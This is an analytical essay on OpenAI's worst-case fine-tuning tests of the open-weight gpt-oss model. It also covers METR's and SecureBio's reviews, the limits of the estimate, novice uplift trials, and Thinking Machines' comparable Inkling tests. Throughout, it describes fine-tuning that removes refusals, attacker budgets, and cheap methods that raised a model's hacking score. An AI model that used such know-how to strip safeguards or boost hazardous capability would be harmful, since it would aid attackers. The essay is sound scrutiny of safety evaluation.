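They don't give the fitted values of p and α, but p = 7 per cent and α = 0.5 would give almost exactly their answer. The square root of 367 is about 19, so 367 real attempts would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones. The chance that 19 independent attempts all fail is 0.93^19, or about 25 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 75 per cent.

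An attacker with a lower target needs far fewer attempts. Repeated attempts must halve the chance of failure once to reach 50 per cent and twice to reach 75 per cent. Under this formula, 50 per cent therefore takes at most half of the 367 attempts estimated for 75 per cent, or about 184, and only 91 with the invented values above. According to a caption in the paper, 50 per cent is professional human level and reaching it would take "hundreds" of attempts. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate for 75 per cent.

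The estimate is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call it naive. If they fitted the curve to the 16 runs described in the model card, 367 attempts is more than twenty times as many as their data covers. The formula also assumes that the score approaches 100 per cent as the number of attempts grows. If gpt-oss could never solve, say, 30 per cent of the professional challenges, its score would not reach 75 per cent however many times it tried.

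Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could manage hundreds of attempts on its own machines, for example while searching open-source code for weaknesses. Nobody else would see the failures, and the group could often check automatically whether an exploit works. In biology, by contrast, checking a plan may take an expert or a laboratory. On somebody else's live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably set off alarms, so the researchers think needing so many would deter attackers who want to stay hidden.

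Some attackers could make the failed attempts on a private copy of the target's software and use only the successful exploit on the real system. That wouldn't work against a network whose layout they couldn't copy, so the need for many attempts protects unfamiliar networks more than it protects widely available software.

### Why OpenAI did not fine-tune for self-improvement

OpenAI's framework tracks a third danger, AI self-improvement, which covers models that speed up AI research, including work on their own successors. The framework rates a model High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI made no special version of gpt-oss for this category.

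Wallace and colleagues did not do this extra fine-tuning because they thought gpt-oss was not close to High and that a little more training was unlikely to change that, since its original training already included many software engineering and research tasks. OpenAI did test the model without the extra training. In the model card, it reports that gpt-oss scored two percentage points below o4-mini at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff, and that o3 and o4-mini remained the company's best models across the tests in this category.

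The hacking results give this decision some support, because it was hard to improve gpt-oss at long computer tasks with a modest amount of extra RL, and AI research consists largely of such tasks. Still, the decision rested on a prediction about what fine-tuning would do, not on an experiment like the ones OpenAI ran for biology and hacking.

### The release decision

OpenAI had planned to release the model in July 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, postponed the launch a few days before it was due. He said the team needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas" again, and he gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that the company could not later retire the model the way it retires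 hosted models. Altman did not say which tests remained, so it isn't clear whether the malicious fine-tuning work caused the delay. The model came out just over three weeks later.

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either biology or cybersecurity. The model card doesn't explain how the group weighed the individual tests.

The evidence for that conclusion was stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, where o3 may itself have been close to the High threshold. OpenAI thought o3 was well below High in cybersecurity, and neither o3 nor gpt-oss could complete even an easy range unaided. The researchers would have had to underestimate gpt-oss by much more than in biology to get the cybersecurity decision wrong.

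OpenAI's judgement that frontier models were well below High in cybersecurity soon became outdated. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated its hosted model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra's rating doesn't make the 2025 decision wrong, because gpt-oss is a much weaker model. But OpenAI could not justify releasing a future open model by showing that it was no better than the company's best hosted one.

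OpenAI also relied on its comparison with other open models, from which it had concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. The High threshold does not require this comparison, but Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. They did not run the same comparison for hacking, so their belief that gpt-oss added little cyber risk rests mostly on its low absolute scores.

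The fine-tuning results were only one factor in the release decision, since OpenAI also considers likely attackers and the available safeguards. OpenAI has not said how much weight it gave the results, or whether it would have released gpt-oss if the fine-tuned version had scored several points higher.

### What OpenAI did for later open models

OpenAI did not repeat the test for its next open-weight release. On 29 October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, two models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to check whether text breaks rules supplied by the user. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company applied the earlier worst-case results to the new models because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data.

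Applying the old results to gpt-oss-safeguard seems reasonable, because an attacker could already download the original gpt-oss and the new training did not make the larger model noticeably more capable in general. On a multilingual knowledge test at the highest reasoning setting, it scored 80.9 per cent, against 81.3 for the original. But if OpenAI underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, it made the same mistake about gpt-oss-safeguard.

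In April 2026, OpenAI released another open-weight model, Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal information from text. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter* gives its size as about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly an eightieth of the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI would have learned very little from a worst-case test in biology or hacking, because Privacy Filter labels names, addresses, passwords and similar details instead of writing answers.

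OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by December 2026. Its list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes several new GPT models but none with open weights. In August, the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of a new chip (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions that a "major US lab" returned to open weights that summer, but its introduction doesn't name the lab, and nothing in OpenAI's list suggests that it was OpenAI.

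## What METR and SecureBio found before and after the release

OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method before it ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. It first tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, a closed model that does about as well as gpt-oss on general tests, and showed that trial to three reviewers. In the model card, OpenAI names them as METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, whose research includes work on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss. METR published its own account of the review on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release.

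### What OpenAI showed METR, and what it asked

METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests. The reviewers could then question the researchers in a meeting that lasted an hour, according to the model card. All the results in this material came from o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the recommendations, and METR used the published paper to check what had changed.

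OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked for a review of its methods instead of an independent test. The experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so OpenAI thought it would be more productive for outsiders to examine the evidence than to repeat the work.

That is a fair reason not to expect METR to spend a seven-figure sum on computing, but it limits what the review can show. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that a methodology review can find flaws in a test's design but can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs it. Suppose a fault in the browsing tool had stopped gpt-oss from opening half the pages it requested. OpenAI's written method would have looked just as sound, but the model's score would have been too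 low. Transcripts might expose such a fault, but METR's transcripts came from a different model.

OpenAI also considered only recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That is enough time to rerun a test or add a dataset, but probably not to give three rival models the same fine-tuning or to study what novices can do with gpt-oss. The absence of that work left two of the larger gaps in the evidence.

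OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights, and METR did not attempt an overall assessment of the model. OpenAI writes in the model card that it engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" its method. METR did review the method, but its published account consists of recommendations and a tally of what OpenAI did about them. It does not include a finding by METR that gpt-oss was below High.

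### The six urgent recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as high urgency. The table gives OpenAI's responses as METR describes them.

| METR's recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run more robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed faults that had inflated scores, then reran all the models | Implemented |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted deliberate errors | Implemented |
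| Plot how biology and hacking scores change with more computing at test time | Published such a plot for one test | Implemented |
| Clarify the computing, expertise and data assumed for low-resource attackers | Described the assumed attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Give refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and separate refusals from lack of skill | Published results for the helpful-only version and details of how it was made | Implemented |
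| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Called the judgement holistic and explained what ProtocolQA adds | Partially addressed |

The extra protocol data probably did the most to make the result believable. Anyone who suspected OpenAI of weak elicitation would have looked first at ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can correct faulty laboratory instructions. OpenAI added the data as advised, and the score barely changed. A sceptic can still argue for a different method or a much larger dataset, but can't say that OpenAI ignored the obvious weakness.

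METR was more generous about low-resource attackers, counting that recommendation as implemented. But the attacker in the paper is low-resource only by the standards of a frontier AI company. Wallace and colleagues don't describe what someone with a few thousand dollars could do, and OpenAI's model card leaves cost estimates for later, so readers still can't tell how cheaply someone could make a similar model.

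METR seems to have given OpenAI too little credit for its plots. It mentions only the biology plot of majority voting, but the paper also plots hacking scores against the number of attempts.

### Nine recommendations or eight?

METR writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. The totals in METR's table add up to 8: 5 of the 7 on elicitation, 2 of the 6 on additional tests, and 1 of the 3 requests for other information. The table does not count the only suggestion about mitigations as incorporated.

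In the model card, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers combined. It acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency. The figure of 9 out of 17 does not appear in the card.

The missing recommendation is most likely the request for clear criteria, which METR counts as only partially addressed and leaves out of its total. OpenAI lists it among the changes it implemented, writing that it "clarified the preparedness criteria". Adding that recommendation to METR's eight gives nine. METR may instead have taken its nine from the model card's "9 of 12", which counts something else. Neither organisation explains the difference.

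The two tallies don't fit together. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. But if METR marked six of the 12 urgent ones, SecureBio and Kang must have marked the other six, which is one more than they made. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, or two reviewers may have rated the urgency of the same one differently. The model card also describes only ten implemented changes, although OpenAI counts 11. The counts are too imprecise for a difference of one to mean much.

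By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. METR does not describe those 11, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was right to pass over most of them. In the model card, OpenAI explains why it declined three urgent recommendations from the combined list, but it gives no public explanation for declining another eight.

The three recommendations it explains don't match any of METR's six, so they presumably came from SecureBio or Kang. One was to use best-of-N throughout the tests, where the model produces several answers and a selection step picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of this and expected little more from full reruns. But it had tried the technique only in hacking, and gpt-oss came closer to High in biology.

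Another suggestion was to measure how well gpt-oss answers the questions that a closed model refuses. Suppose a hosted model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 50 of the rest right. If an attacker takes the refused questions to an open model with its refusals removed and gets 25 more right answers, the attacker's score rises from 50 to 75, even if the open model is weaker overall. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the calculation would reveal little about malicious tasks. That is correct, but it is also a weakness of the tests, because an open model may be most useful to an attacker on the questions that hosted models won't answer.

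The last was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High altogether.

### How much depended on ProtocolQA

METR had the opposite concern about ProtocolQA. OpenAI seemed to rely heavily on the test and had not explained why. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. If a model had to beat all four to count as High, o3 was below the threshold only because of its ProtocolQA result. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss relied on o3 being below that threshold.

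The reviewer who wanted to drop ProtocolQA argued that it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. Under a rule that rates a model High only if it meets the threshold on all four tests, dropping ProtocolQA would have made o3 High. OpenAI kept it as a requirement because it gave a safety signal that the other tests did not, and wrote that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, the test built from unpublished protocols. METR notes that o3 falls short of the experts on that test too, so the judgement no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone.

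Whether o3 passed three of the four tests depends on which experts OpenAI compares it with. On the Tacit Knowledge test, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' pooled answers. If the pooled answers are the baseline, and assuming METR's four tests include this one, o3 passed only two. On ProtocolQA, o3 was about three questions short of the median expert and 16 short of the higher baseline that OpenAI uses. The choice of baseline matters less for the fine-tuned gpt-oss on this test, since it was about 15 questions short of even the median expert.

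### The thresholds OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI first answered the request for criteria by saying that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". Its Preparedness Framework allows this, and the approach has some merit, because no set of question-and-answer tests captures the whole task of making a biological weapon, and a rigid rule could rate a model High for passing four flawed tests. But when a company weighs everything together in private, outsiders can't tell what result would have changed its decision.

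When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. According to METR, OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

Scientists preregister a study by writing down, before they see the data, what result would support their hypothesis. This stops them from changing the criterion afterwards, but it reassures other people only if they can check what the researchers wrote and when. OpenAI's thresholds may well have kept its own staff from changing their criteria, but outsiders have to take the company's word for that.

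Both replies can be true, since OpenAI could set thresholds in advance and treat them as one input to a broader judgement. A model could then cross a threshold without OpenAI rating it High. In the model card, OpenAI calls the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold". It has not explained whether a model must pass that and every other baseline to be rated High, or how it would treat a model that passed most of them.

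METR would ideally like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It recognises that this is difficult when new tests are introduced, as TroubleshootingBench was here, and suggests that developers could instead update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI could easily have shown its thresholds to METR in advance, since METR had already signed a nondisclosure agreement and was reading confidential drafts. OpenAI asked METR to judge only whether the reasons for the thresholds were clear, not whether they were valid, and METR could not say that they were clear.

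### SecureBio's four tests

SecureBio's contribution was different because it involved the fine-tuned gpt-oss itself. The paper includes results from four of its tests:

- **Human Pathogen Capabilities Test:** knowledge needed to work with certain pathogens that experts selected.
- **Molecular Biology Capabilities Test:** 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- **Virology Troubleshooting:** multiple-choice questions about problems in virology experiments. The original uses images, and human experts average 22 per cent on it. Because gpt-oss can't read images, all the models took a set of 101 questions that don't need them.
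- **World-class Biology:** 70 open questions on expertise that only a small number of people have.

Wallace and colleagues report that, on average across the four, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. This narrow lead would amount to three to five questions on the virology set. Here too, DeepSeek's model had not had the same fine-tuning.

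The tie with o3 matters more because o3 was itself close to High. The two models had scored somewhat differently on OpenAI's own biology tests but tied on SecureBio's.

SecureBio's wider assessment was more favourable to OpenAI's case. It also included long biological design tasks, challenges in which the model worked as an agent, and attempts by people to get dangerous help from the model. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This and the tie could both be true, because a model can answer short questions correctly and still go wrong during a long task. But OpenAI published no scores for the longer tasks, so readers can't see how far behind gpt-oss was.

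SecureBio's results do not include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it had finished its analysis. OpenAI relied on these models when it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. OpenAI made that comparison on its own tests, partly because it was also unsure how well the browsing software had worked for DeepSeek's model. SecureBio's results by themselves suggest that gpt-oss was slightly ahead of the best open model SecureBio tested, but they do not show whether newer models had caught up.

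### Who controlled what the public read

METR says at the start of its account that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to give OpenAI the text for review and approval. This seems to be OpenAI's normal practice. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that its outside assessors sign such agreements and that it approves their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Its published sample contract terms require assessors to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the results.

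METR reports that it made one material edit after OpenAI's review, but that the review did not change METR's conclusions. METR's discussion of OpenAI's response on clear criteria had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because OpenAI considers the contents of drafts confidential.

Companies have good reasons to keep drafts private, since they might show reviewers less if every discarded sentence could become public. But this cut concerned the most important disagreement in the review. Readers know about it only because METR disclosed it, and they don't know whether the draft's criteria were clearer than the final paper's, vaguer, or just different.

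SecureBio said less publicly in 2025. It does not appear to have published its own report on gpt-oss, so its findings come from OpenAI's paper and model card. Wallace and colleagues also say the two organisations ran the automated tests together. OpenAI chose which of SecureBio's findings to publish and how to summarise the rest, though none of this is a reason to doubt the scores.

SecureBio published stricter principles for its own work in 2026. It commits to controlling its analysis and write-up and to disclosing any funding. Developers may see a report early and point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio leaves something out, it will state whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also plans to publish its own report or statement alongside the developer's to prevent its findings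 from being taken out of context.

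## Whether the gpt-oss estimate was high enough

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended on how close its researchers had come to the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short. They list small training sets, simple tools, the absence of further pre-training, and noisy tests as limitations. The first three probably made the estimate too low, since better data, better tools or more pre-training would likely have raised the scores. Noise could have pushed it in either direction.

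### The limits OpenAI acknowledged

The training data left out some of the skills that matter most. The hacking data covered encryption puzzles well but contained no real zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. An attacker who collected such examples might train a better hacking model than OpenAI's. In biology, there is some evidence that more data of the same kind would have added little. The researchers made extra material on faulty laboratory protocols, and the ProtocolQA score hardly changed.

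Some of the training data could also have made the model look more dangerous than it was, because practice on similar questions can raise a test score without making a model more useful in a laboratory. The researchers trained it on another part of the public collection that includes ProtocolQA, and on material made with Gryphon Scientific, which also helped write the Tacit Knowledge test. But the biology training added less than five points on each of the four main tests, so this effect was probably small.

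Simple tools matter more in hacking than in biology. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which more elaborate software improved results by tracking a task and delegating parts of it to other AI agents. Such software might prevent some of gpt-oss's hacking failures, and an attacker could add it without retraining the model.

The hardest effect to estimate is that of the missing pre-training, which could have restored the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes models hard to compare. The browser made up for part of the gap, since the model could look up facts it had never learned. But a model with little knowledge of a field may be worse at searching it, as human non-experts are. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

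When researchers try several methods and report the best score, noise tends to make that score too high, even though it is equally likely to raise or lower the score on a single test. If researchers test five equally good versions of a model, one will score highest by luck, and its score will probably overstate its ability. Luck may account for part of the small gains in hacking from the other methods OpenAI tried.

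Wallace and colleagues also report no chemistry tests, although OpenAI's High threshold covers biology and chemistry together and the training data included some chemistry. Their results therefore can't be used to judge how much a fine-tuned gpt-oss would help someone make a chemical weapon.

The estimate was probably too low, but how much that matters depends on the test. On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned model fell six questions out of 52 short of the expert baseline. Better tools and data could plausibly close that gap. The gap was much larger on ProtocolQA, where the model fell short by 28 questions out of 108.

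### Tests by other researchers

No outside group appears to have repeated OpenAI's test at a similar cost. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much further training increases gpt-oss's dangerous capabilities, beyond the effect of removing its refusals. OpenAI described its procedure only in outline, to avoid helping attackers, and kept the fine-tuned weights private. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that anyone checking the result has to pay for a new training run and find substitutes for OpenAI's private data.

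A version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers at such conferences judge a paper's methods and argument but do not normally rerun its experiments, so acceptance does not mean that anyone has repeated the test. In the original abstract, Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the conference abstract, they write instead that they came to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited", although the experiments measured test scores rather than harm.

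The closest evidence on further training comes from other models. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful chemistry. It started with open models that no longer refused requests, so any gain should reflect greater skill, not greater willingness to answer. Further training closed about 39 per cent of the gap between Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and an unrestricted version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger hosted model.

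That is a much larger effect than OpenAI's biology training had. The gains also grew with the amount of training data, which makes OpenAI's small datasets look like a more serious limit. But Llama 3.3 had not been through anything like gpt-oss's RL training, so it probably had more room to improve. It was also trained in a different field and learned from a stronger model. OpenAI's result could therefore be right for gpt-oss even if it would be badly wrong for Llama.

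The same research suggests that some scores overstate the danger. Kaunismaa and colleagues put deliberate mistakes into good answers and tested whether automated marking lowered the scores. Marking by a list of expected technical terms did so for only 10.5 per cent of the mistakes, while comparing each answer with reference answers, step by step, detected 50.9 per cent. One wrong temperature or solvent can ruin a chemical procedure, so an answer can get most of the marks and still be useless. OpenAI checked the automated marking of Gryphon Free Response against an expert's judgement, but the fine-tuned model's score of 71.5 still does not mean that 71.5 per cent of its plans would work.

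*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small budget could greatly improve a model's hacking ability. It came out in May 2025, three months before gpt-oss. The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, and limited themselves to eight hours on one H100 chip, which would cost about $16 at a rental price of $2 an hour. They raised the model's score on 36 challenges from a high-school hacking competition by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline. A 40 per cent increase would take a model from 10 solved challenges to 14, for example.

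Wei and colleagues did this without a stronger model or any outside help. They considered five kinds of improvement, including repeated attempts, a higher limit on the number of steps, and training the model on its own successes. OpenAI's hacking scores already counted 12 attempts at each challenge, so its estimate already included some of the same gain. The easier challenges and the weaker starting model probably account for some of the remaining difference. Even so, the study casts doubt on using a seven-figure budget to measure how hard an attacker has tried. Wei and colleagues got much of their improvement from changes that cost almost nothing, while OpenAI spent its effort mainly on RL.

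An outside developer, Reflection AI, has since tested gpt-oss in its released form. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an American open-weight model called Beam, compares 13 open models on several SecureBio tests. The models answered the knowledge questions without tools. On the test about human pathogens, the lowest score was 48.3 per cent, against SecureBio's expert reference of 31. On the test of basic molecular biology, the lowest score was 43.2, against a reference of 33. So gpt-oss did better than the typical expert on both tests without any fine-tuning.

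Reflection AI also gave the models 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. The unmodified gpt-oss refused 61.3 per cent of the time, more than any other model except Beam and Muse Glimmer. Nobody had tried to trick it into answering the rest. The same model had refused every question on Gryphon Free Response, so that test was a poor guide to how it would treat other risky questions.

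### Why even a strong attack gives a lower bound

Wallace and colleagues set out to find an upper limit on the model's capability, but an experiment of this kind can only show that a model is at least as capable as the best version the researchers made. Apart from noise in the scores, the testers' best score cannot be higher than the best score an attacker within the assumed budget could reach, because the attacker could use the testers' methods too. A new method can raise the testers' score and bring it closer to that maximum, but it can't show that no better method exists.

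Testing with prompts alone has the same weakness, usually to a greater degree. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that altering a model gives a firmer lower bound on its worst behaviour than prompting it. If a hundred prompts fail to produce a dangerous answer, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right words. Training the model towards the behaviour makes the second explanation less likely. Someone who can alter the weights can also use any prompt, so their best result can't be worse than what prompts alone achieve.

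Suppose the best prompts get a model to 40 on a hazard test and fine-tuning gets it to 60. Both scores are lower bounds, but a developer who stopped at 40 would have underestimated the model by at least 20 points. If fine-tuning had also reached only 40, the developer would have more reason to think the model's limit was near 40. The limit could still be higher, because the training might have used poor data or the wrong settings.

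Testers can be more confident in an estimate if they try methods that would fail for different reasons. OpenAI did more of this in hacking than in biology, and all its hacking methods gave similar results. But they all used the same basic terminal, so if the terminal was holding the model back, they could all have stopped at the same score, well below the model's real limit.

The choice of technique can matter even when the aim is just to remove refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues found that one technique could lower the quality of a model's answers while another did not. The small fall in gpt-oss's ProtocolQA score after OpenAI removed its refusals could be noise or slight damage of this kind.

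In a March 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues write that researchers agree such tests are needed but have not settled how to do them. They know of no published toolkit that covers everything an attacker might do to a model. Most research has looked at fine-tuning, although other changes to a model can also make it less safe. Results depend on the training settings, and defences that hold against one attack can fail against another. They add that a little training and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable than its developer advertises.

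Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much the need to find training data would hinder an attacker. If suitable data is easy to collect or generate, OpenAI's results are less likely to be an upper bound for novices. METR's review also could not establish whether the estimate was high enough, because METR examined the method but did not run it. Attack methods will also keep improving after the release, which makes a lower bound measured in 2025 less informative each year.

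### What novices did in a real laboratory

These results are all test scores, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns what a novice can do with a model's help. The largest public laboratory trial on that question ran from June to August 2025, as OpenAI was finishing gpt-oss. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver genes into cells.

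The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use leading hosted models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models. Nobody received a protocol or a list of the right materials, and the inventory they chose from included irrelevant items.

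The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The two groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree on this measure or on any single task, although 68.8 per cent of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without.

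The models did seem to help people get further. Participants who had them grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean access made success less likely, to 2.62.

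Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation suggests that even if language models had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would more often than not have failed to find a significant difference. The result is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 model could turn most novices into competent virologists, but a smaller effect is still possible, and it would matter if many people tried.

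The results are very different for work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without language models on written questions and coding tasks, including three of the SecureBio tests that OpenAI used. In that study, access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On one task, designing DNA fragments, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The only test without a clear benefit was a set of long virology problems, where the novices without models did slightly better.

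Laboratory work requires skills that a written test doesn't, such as steady hands, sterile technique and noticing when cells look wrong. Manual skill was one obstacle in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but the models also often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

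### What the trial implies for a fine-tuned gpt-oss

Nobody in the trial used gpt-oss, with or without fine-tuning. The best argument for applying the result to gpt-oss is that the hosted models were among the strongest available, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better overall than o3. Refusals probably made little difference, since the tasks were harmless and the classifiers were off. A novice might have found gpt-oss less useful than the hosted models, because it can't read images and 60 per cent of the participants with language models uploaded images. It would be surprising if the same people had done far better with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

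The argument is weaker for people unlike those participants. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker, and someone who already knows how to grow cells might get much more from a model that can plan an experiment or correct a sequence. An expert could also spot many of the model's mistakes. The trial did not cover obtaining or spreading a dangerous organism, or the openly harmful questions for which a model without refusals is most useful. It also lasted only eight weeks, and someone can keep a downloaded model for much longer.

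Reflection AI ran a smaller trial that more closely resembled the threat. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, and they did no laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a strong open model from China. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

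Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion on its own, because it had no comparison group working without a model. The scores of zero do suggest that most novices could not produce a usable plan in an afternoon. But a developer worried about a rare catastrophe should care less about the median than about the person who scored 56, and whether that person could have done as well without the model.

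## Thinking Machines' Inkling: a smaller version of the same test

About a year after OpenAI published its paper, another American company, Thinking Machines Lab, used part of the paper's method. The company, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati runs, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the larger gpt-oss model, and accepts images and audio as well as text. Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters, came out on 30 July. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the weights, even commercially.

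Thinking Machines places neither model at the frontier. In its launch post, *Inkling*, the company calls the larger one "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It designed Inkling as a starting point for customisation and sells access to Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune the model without downloading it.

### Removing the refusals

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post published after both models came out, gives the fullest account of the safety testing. The company starts from the same premise as OpenAI, that "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open model. It therefore fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests for CBRN weapons and hacking. Those tests cover what a model knows and whether it can apply that knowledge in realistic settings.

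Thinking Machines reports that the helpful-only versions provided no new uplift on these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. It does not describe a study in which people tried the tasks with and without Inkling, so it seems to have inferred this from the models' own test results.

Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with "the framework for fine-tuning safety" and cites Wallace and colleagues when it argues that fine-tuning lets researchers study a model's true limits in dangerous fields. But its own test covers much less than OpenAI's did.

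| | OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | Thinking Machines' test of Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Skilled team with RL infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget | No public description |
| Removal of refusals | Yes, by RL, to a refusal rate near zero | Yes, by fine-tuning; no public refusal rate |
| Training in dangerous fields | Biology and hacking | None in the public documents |
| Rival models | Three named open models in biology, and o3 | "Existing open-weight models", with no names for this test |
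| Scores of the altered model | Public for biology, partly public for hacking | None public |
| Outside review | Three reviewers of the method; SecureBio also tested the altered model | Four testers; no word on whether they had the altered versions |
| Decision rule | Below the High threshold, with weight also given to marginal risk | No material risk beyond that of existing open models |

Thinking Machines does not appear to have published a longer technical report that would fill these gaps. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, found Inkling's model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs".

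### The scores that are missing

The company did publish refusal scores for the released models. Inkling scored 98.6 per cent on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which tests requests about weapons and violence, it scored 78.0 per cent, the highest of the six open models in the launch post. Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) included another open model, MiniMax M2.7, in its comparison. MiniMax M2.7 scored 86.3 per cent and Inkling-Small scored 71.6 per cent.

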